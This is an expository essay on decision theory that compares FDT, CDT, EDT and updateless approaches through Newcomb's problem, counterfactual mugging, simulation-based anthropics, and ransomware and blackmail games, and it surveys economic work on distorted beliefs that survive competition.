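The reply is weakest in the middle of the range. Two negotiators from the same culture might react identically to an insulting offer and differently to everything else. Or suppose a predictor's forecasts follow changes in the sums of money but take no account of arguments the agent has read. Whether there is a link when an argument is about to change the agent's mind depends on which inputs count as relevant, and pragmatic FDT leaves that to the agent's judgment. The theory also allows that agents with different abilities to find links will legitimately make different choices. In such cases FDT may have no single correct description for the agent to get wrong. The agent can still be wrong about how the forecasts respond to each kind of change, and for the simulator and the gene reader, knowing that is enough to settle what the agent should do.

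### When the predictor knows the agent better than it knows itself

The agent may also not know which decision algorithm it runs. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, observes that most agents don't, and uses this to soften FDT's problem with impossible suppositions. If "my algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent turns out to have, supposing that it returns "take one box" is coherent, because the agent might have had a different algorithm.

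Kocurek's reading keeps FDT's verdicts on the two predictors. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a simulator would have simulated that algorithm, but the agent's genes would have been the same. However, an agent that is certain which function it runs, as an AI system with access to its own source code might be, must again suppose something impossible. The reading may also lose some links that Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep. If a twin on the far side of the universe arrived at the same algorithm independently, changing this agent's algorithm would not change the twin's.

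*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) treats an agent's ignorance of itself as central to the problem. It divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which picks the act. The epistemic system has *imperfect knowledge* of the decision system if it assigns every option a nonzero probability of being chosen. Hoang ranks acts by EDT's standard, not FDT's.

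His first theorem shows that there are problems in which such an agent must expect to choose badly. Suppose there are n closed boxes and a predictor who has all the agent's data and reasons from the same starting probabilities. She can work out how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each box. At least one box must have a probability of 1/n or less, and she puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that does. The agent can do the same calculation, so it knows where the prize is, yet it gives itself at most a 1/n chance of taking that box. With ten boxes, it is at least 90% confident that it will choose the wrong one. Resolving to take the right box doesn't help, because if the agent expected to keep the resolution, the prize would be somewhere else. The problem arises even though the agent understands the predictor perfectly, because the prize's location depends on the agent's beliefs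 about itself.

In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows everything the agent knows and possibly more. She arrives at a probability ω that the agent will take one box, and then fills the closed box with probability ω. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will take one box, and σ² the variance of ω from its point of view, a measure of how far it expects her forecast to depart from p. Hoang shows that

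- the probability of a full box, if the agent takes one box, is p + σ²/p
- the probability of a full box, if it takes both, is p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)), so the agent should take one box if and only if

K/M ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

This is the threshold from earlier, with the right-hand side measuring how much more the predictor knows about the agent's choice than the agent does. If the predictor knows nothing more, σ² is zero and the agent should take both boxes however large the prize is. If p is 50% and the agent thinks her forecast is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the right-hand side is 4%. The agent should then take one box with the usual sums, but both boxes if the prize is $2,000 and the sure sum is $1,000. If her forecast is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the right-hand side is 64% and the agent should take one box in both problems. As she approaches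 omniscience, the right-hand side approaches 100%.

An agent can therefore make a mistake by misjudging what the predictor knows. If it believes she has secret information that she doesn't have, it gives up $1,000 and gains nothing in return. If it overlooks information that would move her forecast to 40% or 60%, it takes both boxes and, by EDT's standard, loses an expected $39,000 with the usual payoffs.

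A follower of FDT worries about a different mistake. As long as the agent doesn't know whether it has the gene, the gene reader knows much more than it does about what it will do, so Hoang's condition favors taking one box. Once the agent has seen its test result, she has no advantage and the condition favors taking both. FDT recommends both boxes before and after the test. Hoang also suggests that a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might predict the current ones remarkably well. By Hoang's standard, that would be reason enough for a student to take one box, but a follower of FDT would first want to know whether the philosopher's forecast depends on the student's reasoning or only on the kind of student who takes the course.

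The theorem assumes that the predictor has all the agent's data. Hoang expects the same pattern when the agent and predictor each have some information the other lacks, but he hasn't proved it. He also sets aside the case where an agent knows its own algorithm and all its inputs but can find out what it will do only by running the algorithm to the end. A simulator with the same data could get the answer sooner by finishing the calculation first.

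## When the agent is unsure which problem it faces, should it use its earlier or its present beliefs?

In the Bomb case, an agent's beliefs from before it read the note could favor one box and its later beliefs the other. A problem called counterfactual mugging raises the same conflict with only money at stake. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a visit from Omega, a predictor that never lies. Omega says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent will never meet Omega again. It first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have committed itself to paying beforehand, for example by signing a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing.

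Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, as in Vaniver's smaller coin bet, paying only loses money. Agents that follow CDT or EDT use their present beliefs and refuse. An agent that follows FDT pays, as does any updateless agent whose earlier beliefs matched Omega's description of the game.

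A commenter on Nesov's post offers an everyday parallel. Two tickets remain in a $10,000 raffle, at $100 each, and one of them will win. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Two readers thought you would owe him the money, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you still have to live near Bob, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you would never have repaid him for a losing ticket.

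### Whose gain is the $4,950?

The $4,950 is a gain from the agent's point of view before the toss. *You're Not One "You"*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that using it as a reason to pay is therefore circular. The essay divides the agent into three people. Alice accepts a bet of this kind, Bob collects if the coin comes up heads, and Clare must decide whether to pay if it comes up tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, so she wants Clare to pay. Clare cares only about herself and refuses, which seems reasonable. If an agent's earlier and later selves also care about different outcomes, the later self can reasonably refuse too. The claim that payers do better on average then means only that they do better by Alice's standard.

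A commenter on the essay replies with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In this variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so paying is better even without averaging over the two outcomes. Clare can still object that paying $100 gains her nothing, because her $10,000 depends on what Bob would have done. But Bob can say the same about her, and if both refuse, whichever of them exists ends up with $9,900 less than if both had paid.

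### Frauds and reversed predictors

Nobody should give $100 to every stranger who claims to be Omega. One commenter on Nesov's post posed as Omega, announced that a coin had come up tails, and asked every reader for the money. Another commenter replied that they didn't believe it.

An agent with such doubts can compare policies across all the visitors it might meet. Suppose a fraud always asks for $100 and never pays anyone. A further possibility, which another commenter called No-mega, asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. These are the average results:

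| Who is really there | Policy: pay when asked | Policy: refuse when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Omega | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Fraud | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | $0 | +$10,000 |

Ignoring No-mega for now, let h be the agent's prior credence that Omega is honest. Paying is the better policy if h × $4,950 is greater than (1 − h) × $100, which is true when h is above 100/5,050, or about 2%.

A fraud always asks, but an honest Omega asks only on tails, so being asked doubles the odds that the visitor is a fraud. (In Bomb, the note could multiply the odds of the rival story by a trillion trillion.) An agent whose credence in an honest Omega was 50% should lower it to about 33%, and one that began at 2% should lower it to about 1%.

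An updateless agent ignores this drop in credence when it chooses, because its policy calculation already allows for an honest Omega asking only half the time. If it put its lower credence into the same formula, it would count the request twice and refuse unless its prior credence was above 3.9%. It could use its present credence if, for every case in which an honest Omega asks, it also counted an equally likely case in which Omega would have paid $10,000. The threshold for the present credence is then 1%, which is equivalent to a prior threshold of 2%. A fully updating agent leaves out the cases in which Omega would have paid, so it refuses even if it is certain that Omega is honest.

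Multiplying both sums by a million leaves the threshold at 2%, but makes it harder to believe in an honest Omega. Some of Nesov's readers imagined an Omega that asks the agent to murder 15 people in return for an immense benefit it would have given if the coin had landed heads. One reply was that an agent in this position is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

No-mega gives the agent a reason to refuse. If the agent's prior credence is q for Omega and r for No-mega, paying gains it $4,950 × q and refusing gains it $10,000 × r. Refusing is therefore better once No-mega is about half as likely as Omega. If No-mega gave refusers only $4,950, the two gains would cancel exactly at equal credence. (A commenter who worked out the original version put the break-even chance of No-mega at 9/29, after counting the $100 payment as $1,000. The correct figure is 99/299, or about 33%.)

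Yudkowsky commented that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. No-mega would therefore pay him if it predicted what he would do knowing about it, but not if it predicted what he would do without that knowledge. Other readers dismissed No-mega because Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't. This is a good reason for an agent that updates, but an updateless agent can't use it so easily, because No-mega pays according to the agent's policy without ever offering it a choice. No-mega may be as likely as Omega given what the agent believed before anyone turned up.

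### Which earlier beliefs?

Even the 50% chance of heads is hard to trace to a time when the agent believed it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, is about where this figure comes from. Omega tells the agent both that the coin was fair and that it came up tails. To arrive at $4,950, the agent has to accept what Omega says about the rules and set aside what it says about the result, although it never knew one without the other.

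Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, observes that people who apply UDT to this problem construct a suitable prior for the agent, in which the agent already understands the game and the coin has an even chance of landing heads. He considers this step extremely important and worth studying in its own right. UDT gives different advice if the agent starts from a different prior. An agent that uses its beliefs from before it heard of Omega may have to refuse because of No-mega. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough physics could have foreseen tails. By that person's beliefs, a policy of paying loses $100.

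Demski makes the choice of starting point harder to ignore by having Omega return every week with the result of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. If the agent's prior justified the first payment, it justifies all the others. After two years, the agent has paid $10,400, and it will keep paying as long as Omega keeps returning. Omega could also use a binary digit of π instead of a coin. The digit could never have been different, so the agent can treat it as a gamble only by using the beliefs it had before it knew the digit.

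A prior can also contain possibilities that the agent would now consider absurd. In another of Demski's examples, the agent's prior assigns a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of acting on present beliefs. Suppose the reward is $20,000. Under that prior, refusing to pay Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even if it has spent its whole life on Earth.

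We can't avoid this simply by giving the agent a narrower prior. An agent that assigns zero probability to a possibility can never learn that it is true, so an agent with a lot to learn needs a broad prior. But a broader prior also leaves more room for lizards. The usual claim that UDT handles counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that the agent has somehow learned what problem it faces, and that nothing else in its prior outweighs Omega's offer.

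### Letting the agent revise its commitment

One of Demski's suggestions is to move the agent's starting point forward over time. At time t, the agent follows the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held at some earlier time f(t), and f(t) eventually passes every date. Suppose the agent has known Omega's rules for years and always goes by the beliefs it held a year ago. If Omega keeps returning with the same toss, the agent pays for a year, losing at most $5,200, and then stops because its year-old beliefs now include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying because a year ago it didn't know how this week's coin would land. The agent also stops taking the lizards into account a year after it learns that it lives on Earth.

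Demski doesn't insist on this rule, but he answers an objection to it from an imaginary Bayesian. The Bayesian says that an updateless agent accepts a loss of money, as judged by its present evidence, only when there is a good reason in its prior to do so, and that a rule against accepting the loss therefore makes the agent ignore good reasons. The Bayesian adds that an agent that expected to follow such a rule would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior may not be good. He also knows of no proof that agents that follow UDT wouldn't want to rewrite themselves, and he thinks an agent with a broad prior probably would, once it saw how badly it was going to learn.

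He then asks the Bayesian to imagine programming an AI system to use the prior that humans would endorse. The programmers have narrowed the options to two priors, and acting on an even mixture of them would lead to catastrophe. They would surely want the system to find out which prior was right and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, which they are still working out.

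This reply works only if correcting a prior is different from updating it. If news that the coin came up tails counted as a correction, the agent would refuse Omega the first time it was asked. News that the coin had two tails presumably should count. But many Bayesians hold that a 50% chance only describes somebody's ignorance. If so, no fact about the coin makes 50% the correct prior. Demski accepts that his view requires a standard for priors that goes beyond accuracy, and he isn't sure exactly when an agent should update. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that he last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

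Macé, Clifton and Kollin had earlier proposed a clearer boundary in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When their agent thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it, it works out what prior it should have started with had it known of that possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that revised prior. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original proposal also allowed the agent to revise its prior after thinking harder about how to set priors.

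### Alice and the crazy driver

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or dare. A predictor moves first and Alice sees what it does. It swerves if it expects her to dare regardless, and dares if it expects her to swerve in response. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

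After the predictor dares, it occurs to Alice for the first time that there may be crazy predictors, who dare no matter what they expect her to do. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to meeting one. Under this revised prior, her plan to dare is worth −10c and a plan to swerve if the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is greater than 10%.

Alice's revised prior assigns a probability to an idea that the predictor's move gave her, but she doesn't update on the move itself. A normal predictor would have foreseen her plan and swerved, so she can be certain that she is about to crash, but she doesn't use that evidence. If c is 5%, she should still dare. If c is large, though, revising the prior has much the same effect as updating. For example, if she had no better basis for setting c and treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely,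 c would be 50% and she would swerve.

She could have set aside some probability from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. Macé and colleagues agree that this might save her from some bad commitments, but she would still have to decide what to do when a particular possibility occurred to her.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to learn. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares and she gets −1. If she could never have thought of them, or would have ignored the idea, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Crazy predictors do exist, so Alice learned something true, but it made her worse off because the predictor knew how she would respond to learning it.

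Refusing to learn does not always work. If c is 20%, Alice averages −2 by always daring, because one predictor in five crashes into her, but she gets −1 every time if she changes her mind. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that ignores a new possibility whenever acting on it would let others exploit the agent. They prefer an agent that can be exploited, because one that ignores such possibilities can end up committed to a policy that, by its own revised prior, was a bad bet from the start.

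The advice depends heavily on c, and there is no agreed way to calculate c. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how credences should respond to new possibilities. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but it doesn't determine how much probability Alice should give the new one.

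### The marble problem

Learning more can also lead to worse choices when there is no predictor and everyone understands the problem perfectly. The standard example comes from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. A donor puts ten people in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On tails, nine become deciders; on heads, one does. If all the deciders say yes, the donor gives a charity $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say no, the charity gets $700 either way, and if they disagree, it gets nothing.

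Before the toss, the group should agree to say no, because yes is worth an average of $550 and no is worth $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider should now be 90% confident of tails, which makes yes worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. If every decider reasons this way, the charity receives an average of $550 instead of $700. She is right to be 90% confident of tails, but using that figure to choose leads her to the wrong answer, because on tails nine people each give extra weight to the same donation.

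Counterfactual mugging is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent share a bank account. If a coin lands tails, 999 of them receive a marble, and if it lands heads, only one does. Omega asks those with marbles whether the account should take a deal that loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. A policy of saying yes has an expected value of $4,950. But a copy that receives a marble is 99.9% confident of tails, so it expects saying yes to lose 0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $89.90. Now suppose that nobody receives a marble on heads, and Omega instead predicts what someone with a marble would have said. A copy with a marble is then certain of tails, which puts it in the position of Nesov's agent.

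### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

As with the transparent boxes, a follower of CDT may act differently if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega tells the simulated agent that it landed tails and asks for $100, so the agent can't infer from the request how the coin landed. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real agent's money in either case, expects to gain $4,950 by paying, so it would pay using only its present beliefs.

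This agreement holds even when fraud is possible. An honest Omega now asks a real or simulated agent to pay however the coin lands, so the request isn't evidence of fraud. The agent should pay if its credence that Omega is honest is above 2%, the same threshold as before.

The agent can't get the right answer just by counting simulations, though. Suppose that Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, so a policy of paying loses slightly on average. If Omega runs two simulations on heads, the agent might think it has a two-thirds chance of being one of them and decide that paying is an excellent deal. But if Omega acts on the answer of only one simulation, picked at random, a simulated agent's answer has only a 50% chance of mattering. Paying then has an expected gain of 2/3 × 1/2 × $100 = $33.33 and an expected cost of 1/3 × $101 = $33.67, so the agent should refuse.

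In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for a general way to assign such beliefs so that CDT agrees with the best advance policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of being the predictor's simulation expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box. They suggest that an agent might reasonably think this way even if the predictor doesn't simulate it. If a prediction is bound to match what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as a copy of itself.

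A less accurate predictor shows why the exact probabilities matter. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the closed box at random. Its predictions are then 75% accurate. If the predictor runs a simulation, the agent chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality; otherwise the agent chooses only once. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should believe in such cases. "Halfers" keep the chance that there is a simulation at 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being in it. "Thirders" treat the three occasions on which the agent might be choosing as equally likely, so its chance of being in the simulation is 1/3.

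Thirders and halfers who follow CDT would both take one box with the usual sums. But if the prize is $2,500 and the sure sum is $1,000, one-boxing pays $1,875 on average and two-boxing pays $1,625. A thirder expects one-boxing to gain 1/3 × $2,500 = $833 and cost 2/3 × $1,000 = $667, and so correctly takes one box. A halfer expects it to gain $625 and cost $750, and so takes both. Cooper and colleagues build on an earlier proof that CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best to choose in advance, if every link to the agent runs through exact copies of it.

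They extend this to links that are much less like simulation. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, with no memory of the other awakening. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. It is as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore assign credence 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. With these beliefs, the best advance policy is among those that CDT allows.

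Cooper and colleagues find suitable beliefs whenever the other party's behavior depends smoothly on the agent's policy. CDT may also permit worse policies, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will pick the best one. Their method can fail if the dependence has sudden jumps, as it would with a predictor who rewarded only agents certain to take one box. They show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT agree with the best policy.

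Their standard for the best policy is also evidential. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent choosing a policy at any later time would still take both boxes. To favor taking one box, it would have to imagine choosing before it was born, so the problem of picking a starting point arises here too.

The simulation argument also depends on what the agent cares about. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, raised this point about the Bomb case. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself can reason that, if it is a simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, going Left will burn it to death, so it should go Right however likely it is to be a simulation. The same agent would refuse to pay Omega, because if it is simulated, the $10,000 goes to someone else.

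Wei Dai thinks this is a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, though designers could leave such values out of an AI. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person, before opening their eyes, would want to commit to going Left. Wei Dai agreed, but he didn't know what to say to someone who had made no such commitment and now preferred to go Right.

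## What if the agent misjudges the payoffs in a game against a predictor?

The predictor in the Bomb case has no motive for planting a bomb. Pragmatic FDT suggests that the case is easier to understand if she has one. Suppose she is a criminal who can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to unlock them. Paying the ransom corresponds to going Right, and refusing corresponds to going Left despite the bomb. Before attacking, she predicts whether the company would pay. If she expects it to pay, she attacks and leaves a note. If she expects it to refuse, she doesn't attack, because a failed attack wastes her effort and may bring bad publicity and the police.

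This turns the Bomb case into a game in which both sides have something to lose. The company can be wrong about its own losses or the criminal's, and either mistake can change whether she attacks.

### The predictor as a player

In game theory, a *best response* is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other players do. According to a 2026 account of pragmatic FDT, a counterfactual predictor is just another player, and what she does after making her forecast is a best response to that forecast. The ultimatum game offers a comparison. A proposer offers to split $100 with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A proposer who expects the responder to accept anything should offer $1, and one who expects the responder to reject anything under $40 should offer $40. The proposer who offers $40 is responding in an ordinary way to a rejection that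 never happens.

We can always rewrite a predictor as a player in this way, because we can invent payoffs to fit any rule for what she does after each forecast. If we suppose that she values following the rule at 1 and breaking it at 0, following it is her best response. Predictor A, who fills the transparent box for agents that would leave the $1,000 behind, becomes a player who enjoys rewarding such agents. But we learn nothing from these invented aims that we didn't already know from the rule. If we knew a criminal's real aims, by contrast, we could work out what she would do if the police doubled the fine.

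An agent that knows the rule a predictor uses to respond to its policy doesn't need to know the predictor's aims, and the predictor need not have any. But extortionists don't usually reveal their rules, so the agent has to infer the rule from what the extortionist stands to gain or lose. If it misjudges her payoffs, it may also misjudge how she will respond to its policy.

### Four companies and an attacker

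Suppose that losing the files would cost the company $10,000. The attacker gains $100 if the company pays and loses $50 if it refuses.

| | Company would pay | Company would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She attacks | Company −$100, attacker +$100 | Company −$10,000, attacker −$50 |
| She doesn't attack | $0 for both | $0 for both |

Suppose also that she forecasts perfectly. A company that follows CDT and knows all the payoffs would pay after an attack, because $100 is less than $10,000. She foresees this and attacks, so the company loses $100. A company that follows FDT would refuse, so she leaves it alone and it loses nothing.

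Another company follows CDT but wrongly believes that losing its files would cost $50, when it would actually cost $10,000. It would refuse to pay $100 to avoid a $50 loss, so she leaves it alone too, and its mistake saves it $100.

The last company follows FDT. It thinks the attacker is a predictor who attacks only companies that would pay, but she makes no forecasts and attacks everyone. The company refuses to pay, expecting this policy to protect it, and loses $10,000. If it had known that she attacks everyone, it would have paid and lost only $100. An FDT company that makes the opposite mistake, taking a predictor for an indiscriminate attacker, loses only the $100 it pays, which it could have kept by refusing.

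Most predictors fall somewhere between these two attackers. Let ε be the chance that she attacks a company that would refuse, and suppose she always attacks companies that would pay. The expected losses are:

- Refuse: ε × $10,000
- Pay: $100

Refusing is the better policy if ε is below 1%. If she is equally likely to overlook a company that would pay, paying costs $100 × (1 − ε), and the threshold falls to 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. ε also includes the company's uncertainty about how she chooses whom to attack. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that she attacks everyone, it should pay, however well she could forecast.

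As in the Bomb case, the threshold is roughly the demand divided by the damage, so a company that follows FDT can also go wrong by misjudging the damage. Suppose she attacks 5% of refusers. The company should pay, but if it thinks the damage would be only $1,000, it calculates a threshold of 10%, refuses, and loses $500 on average. If she attacks only 0.1% of refusers, the company should refuse and lose $10 on average. But if it thinks the damage would be $1 million, it calculates a threshold of 0.01% and pays $100.

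The FDT company can't gain from these mistakes the way the CDT company gained from its own. If the attacker responds only to what a company would do, an FDT company with accurate beliefs already has the best available policy, so a false belief can only leave that policy unchanged or make it worse.

### What the attacker stands to gain

The attacker's payoffs determine how likely a company must be to pay for an attack to be worthwhile. If the company would pay with probability q, she expects to make q × $100 − (1 − q) × $50, which is positive only if q is above one third. She would lose an average of $5 by attacking a company that would pay 30% of the time, so she has no incentive to attack it. If she attacks it by mistake, the company loses an average of $7,030, which is less than the $10,000 it would lose if it always refused.

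This policy depends on the company knowing her costs. If a refusal costs her only $10, she expects to make $23 by attacking the same company, so she attacks. The company then loses an average of $7,030 because it overestimated her cost by $40.

Suppose instead that a competitor secretly gives her $70 for every company that refuses and loses its files. She now makes $20 when a company refuses, so she attacks every company, whatever she expects it to do. Even if she still predicts perfectly, a company can no longer avoid an attack by being one that would refuse.

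Forecasting also has to earn the attacker more than it costs. If half of all companies would pay, attacking everyone earns her an average of $25 per company. Attacking only the payers raises that average to $50, so she should spend up to $25 per company on a perfect forecast. If forecasts cost more than that, she does better to attack everyone, and the refusers lose their files. If fewer than a third of companies would pay, attacking everyone loses money, so she has to forecast or give up. Whether refusing protects a company therefore depends partly on what other companies would do.

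An attacker might also want companies to think that she doesn't forecast. Accurate FDT companies pay nothing to a predictor, but they would pay $100 to someone they knew attacked everyone. She could exploit this by publicly destroying her research on them and attacking them all. To decide whether to pay, a company therefore needs to know why she attacks everyone. If she chose to do so because she foresaw that companies like this one would pay, FDT favors refusing, because a policy of refusing would have given her no reason to attack everyone. If she would have attacked everyone anyway, the company should pay.

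### Threats nobody wants to carry out

The ransomware game has two *Nash equilibria*, pairs of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In one, the attacker attacks and the company pays. In the other, the company would refuse to pay, so the attacker leaves it alone. Many game theorists would reject the second equilibrium because it relies on a threat that the company wouldn't want to carry out. If the company were attacked, refusing would mean losing $10,000 to avoid paying $100. These theorists would require each player's policy to be best from every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches, and refusing isn't best after an attack.

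*On Functional Decision Theory* gives the same analysis of blackmail. Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is thinking of demanding hush money. If he exposes her attempt, his secret comes out and everyone learns that she is a blackmailer, so both suffer. Paying is better for Donald, and Stormy knows it, so she blackmails him. If she knew that he would irrationally expose her, she would leave him alone. As with the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares call the more profitable disposition rational, and Schwarz calls it irrational.

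A good predictor gives Donald a partial answer to the game theorists. The predictor doesn't have to decide whether a rational person would carry out his threat, because she can foresee whether he will. But this helps only if he would carry it out, and an accurate follower of CDT would not.

Schwarz makes the example stronger by reducing the demand to a single payment of $1, with ruin as the alternative. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, no matter how rarely people who would refuse are blackmailed. MacAskill takes a similar view of the Bomb case.

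A commenter replied in October 2022 that FDT may also recommend paying. If the blackmailer sometimes blackmails people without considering how they would respond, FDT pays when the demand is small enough. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. The victim should then refuse a demand of $1 only if the chance of being blackmailed despite a policy of refusing is below 1 in 100,000, but should refuse a demand of $99,000 if that chance is below 99%.

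Schwarz answered that FDT still refuses to pay $1 at some level of reliability. This is true, but a victim with ordinary doubts should make the safe choice under either theory, as in the Bomb case.

### Believing that the files are worthless

The CDT company that underestimated its losses had the same policy as an FDT company that estimated them accurately, but for a different reason. It would have refused because it thought refusing would cost it little.

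The attacker also needs to know about the company's mistake. The operational researcher Peter Bennett called a situation in which the players see different games a *hypergame*. Here the company sees a game in which refusing costs it $50, and the attacker may or may not realize this. These are a CDT company's results:

| | She expects it to refuse | She expects it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the damage would be $10,000 | $0 | −$100 |
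| It thinks the damage would be $50 | $0 | −$10,000 |

Whatever the predictor expects, the company does at least as well by knowing the true payoffs. A false belief about them helps only if it changes the predictor's forecast. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with having accurate beliefs corresponding to taking both boxes.

Suppose she notices the false belief with probability v, and otherwise assumes that the company will pay like everyone else. The mistaken company then loses an average of (1 − v) × $10,000, while one that knows the truth pays and loses $100. The mistake is therefore an advantage only if v is above 99%.

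The company also has to be very confident that its files are nearly worthless. If it assigns probability x to the damage being $10,000, it expects a refusal to cost (1 − x) × $50 + x × $10,000. This is less than $100 only if x is below about 0.5%. A company that is 99% sure would pay, so she attacks it.

The best position for a CDT company is to know the truth while the attacker thinks it doesn't. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* suggested that the real lesson of blackmail is that it is better for others to consider you irrational, which you can arrange without being irrational. Schwarz agreed, but added that in a sense it would also be better to have been irrational all along. Pretending works only against a predictor who can be fooled, and the more accurate she is, the more the company needs to believe what it appears to believe.

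### Mistakes that survive competition

Economists have studied whether competition would eliminate people who misjudge their payoffs. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006) consider players who act on a distorted version of their payoffs, while their success depends on the real ones. They show that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player. So if players with higher real payoffs multiply at the expense of the others, evolution won't eliminate the distortion. According to the working-paper version, the benefit comes from the distortion's effect on how opponents play.

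Suppose, for example, that two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is 1 minus their combined output. If both judge the payoffs correctly, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose one firm overestimates the price by 0.03 and so produces slightly too much. If its rival doesn't react, the mistake reduces the firm's profit by only 0.2%, because profit changes little near the best output. But if the rival knows that the firm will overproduce, it cuts its own output. The price then falls less than it otherwise would, and the mistaken firm's profit rises by 2.8%.

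Small mistakes like this don't help the company in the ransomware game. A company that thinks its files are worth $9,000 instead of $10,000 would still pay. The company would have to value them at less than $100 to change the attacker's forecast.

In most of this literature, distortions survive only if other players can at least partly observe them. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, argues that this result depends on an assumption the models make about every stage of the evolutionary process. The condition may therefore not hold in general, but it does hold for our company, because the attacker can't respond to a belief that doesn't affect anything she sees.

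Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study players who know the payoffs but may be wrong about their opponents' strategies. If the opponent's real strategy is *s*, the player believes it is ψ(*s*) and chooses the best response to ψ(*s*). The player's actual payoff still depends on *s*. A player may misjudge how much an opponent has changed its behavior, but not the direction of the change.

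In a *biased-belief equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best response to what that player believes the other is doing, and neither player could reliably get a higher real payoff by having a different bias. Heller and Winter assume that players stick to their biases and that opponents can detect a change in them. They show that their results still hold if the probability of detection is close enough to 1. They suggest that people might maintain a bias by reading only partisan newspapers, following an ideology, or having a naive or narcissistic personality.

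Accurate beliefs can be a disadvantage in this model. Suppose one of the two firms always knows what its rival will produce and chooses the best response. If the rival stubbornly believes that the accurate firm will produce nothing, the rival produces 1/2, and the accurate firm's best response is to produce 1/4. The stubborn firm earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 it would have earned if it had known the truth, and the accurate firm earns only 1/16. Like the accurate CDT company, the accurate firm loses because its opponent can count on it to respond as well as it can, even when its options are poor. It could protect itself by always assuming that its rival will produce 1/3 and ignoring any evidence to the contrary.

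Heller and Winter find that the biases that survive are often wishful. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, so that each wants to charge more when the other does. A shop that overestimates its rival's price raises its own, its rival responds by charging more, and both profit. Wishful thinking also survives between firms that choose how much to produce. Pessimism survives instead in some less common games, where one player wants to match the other's changes and the other wants to offset them.

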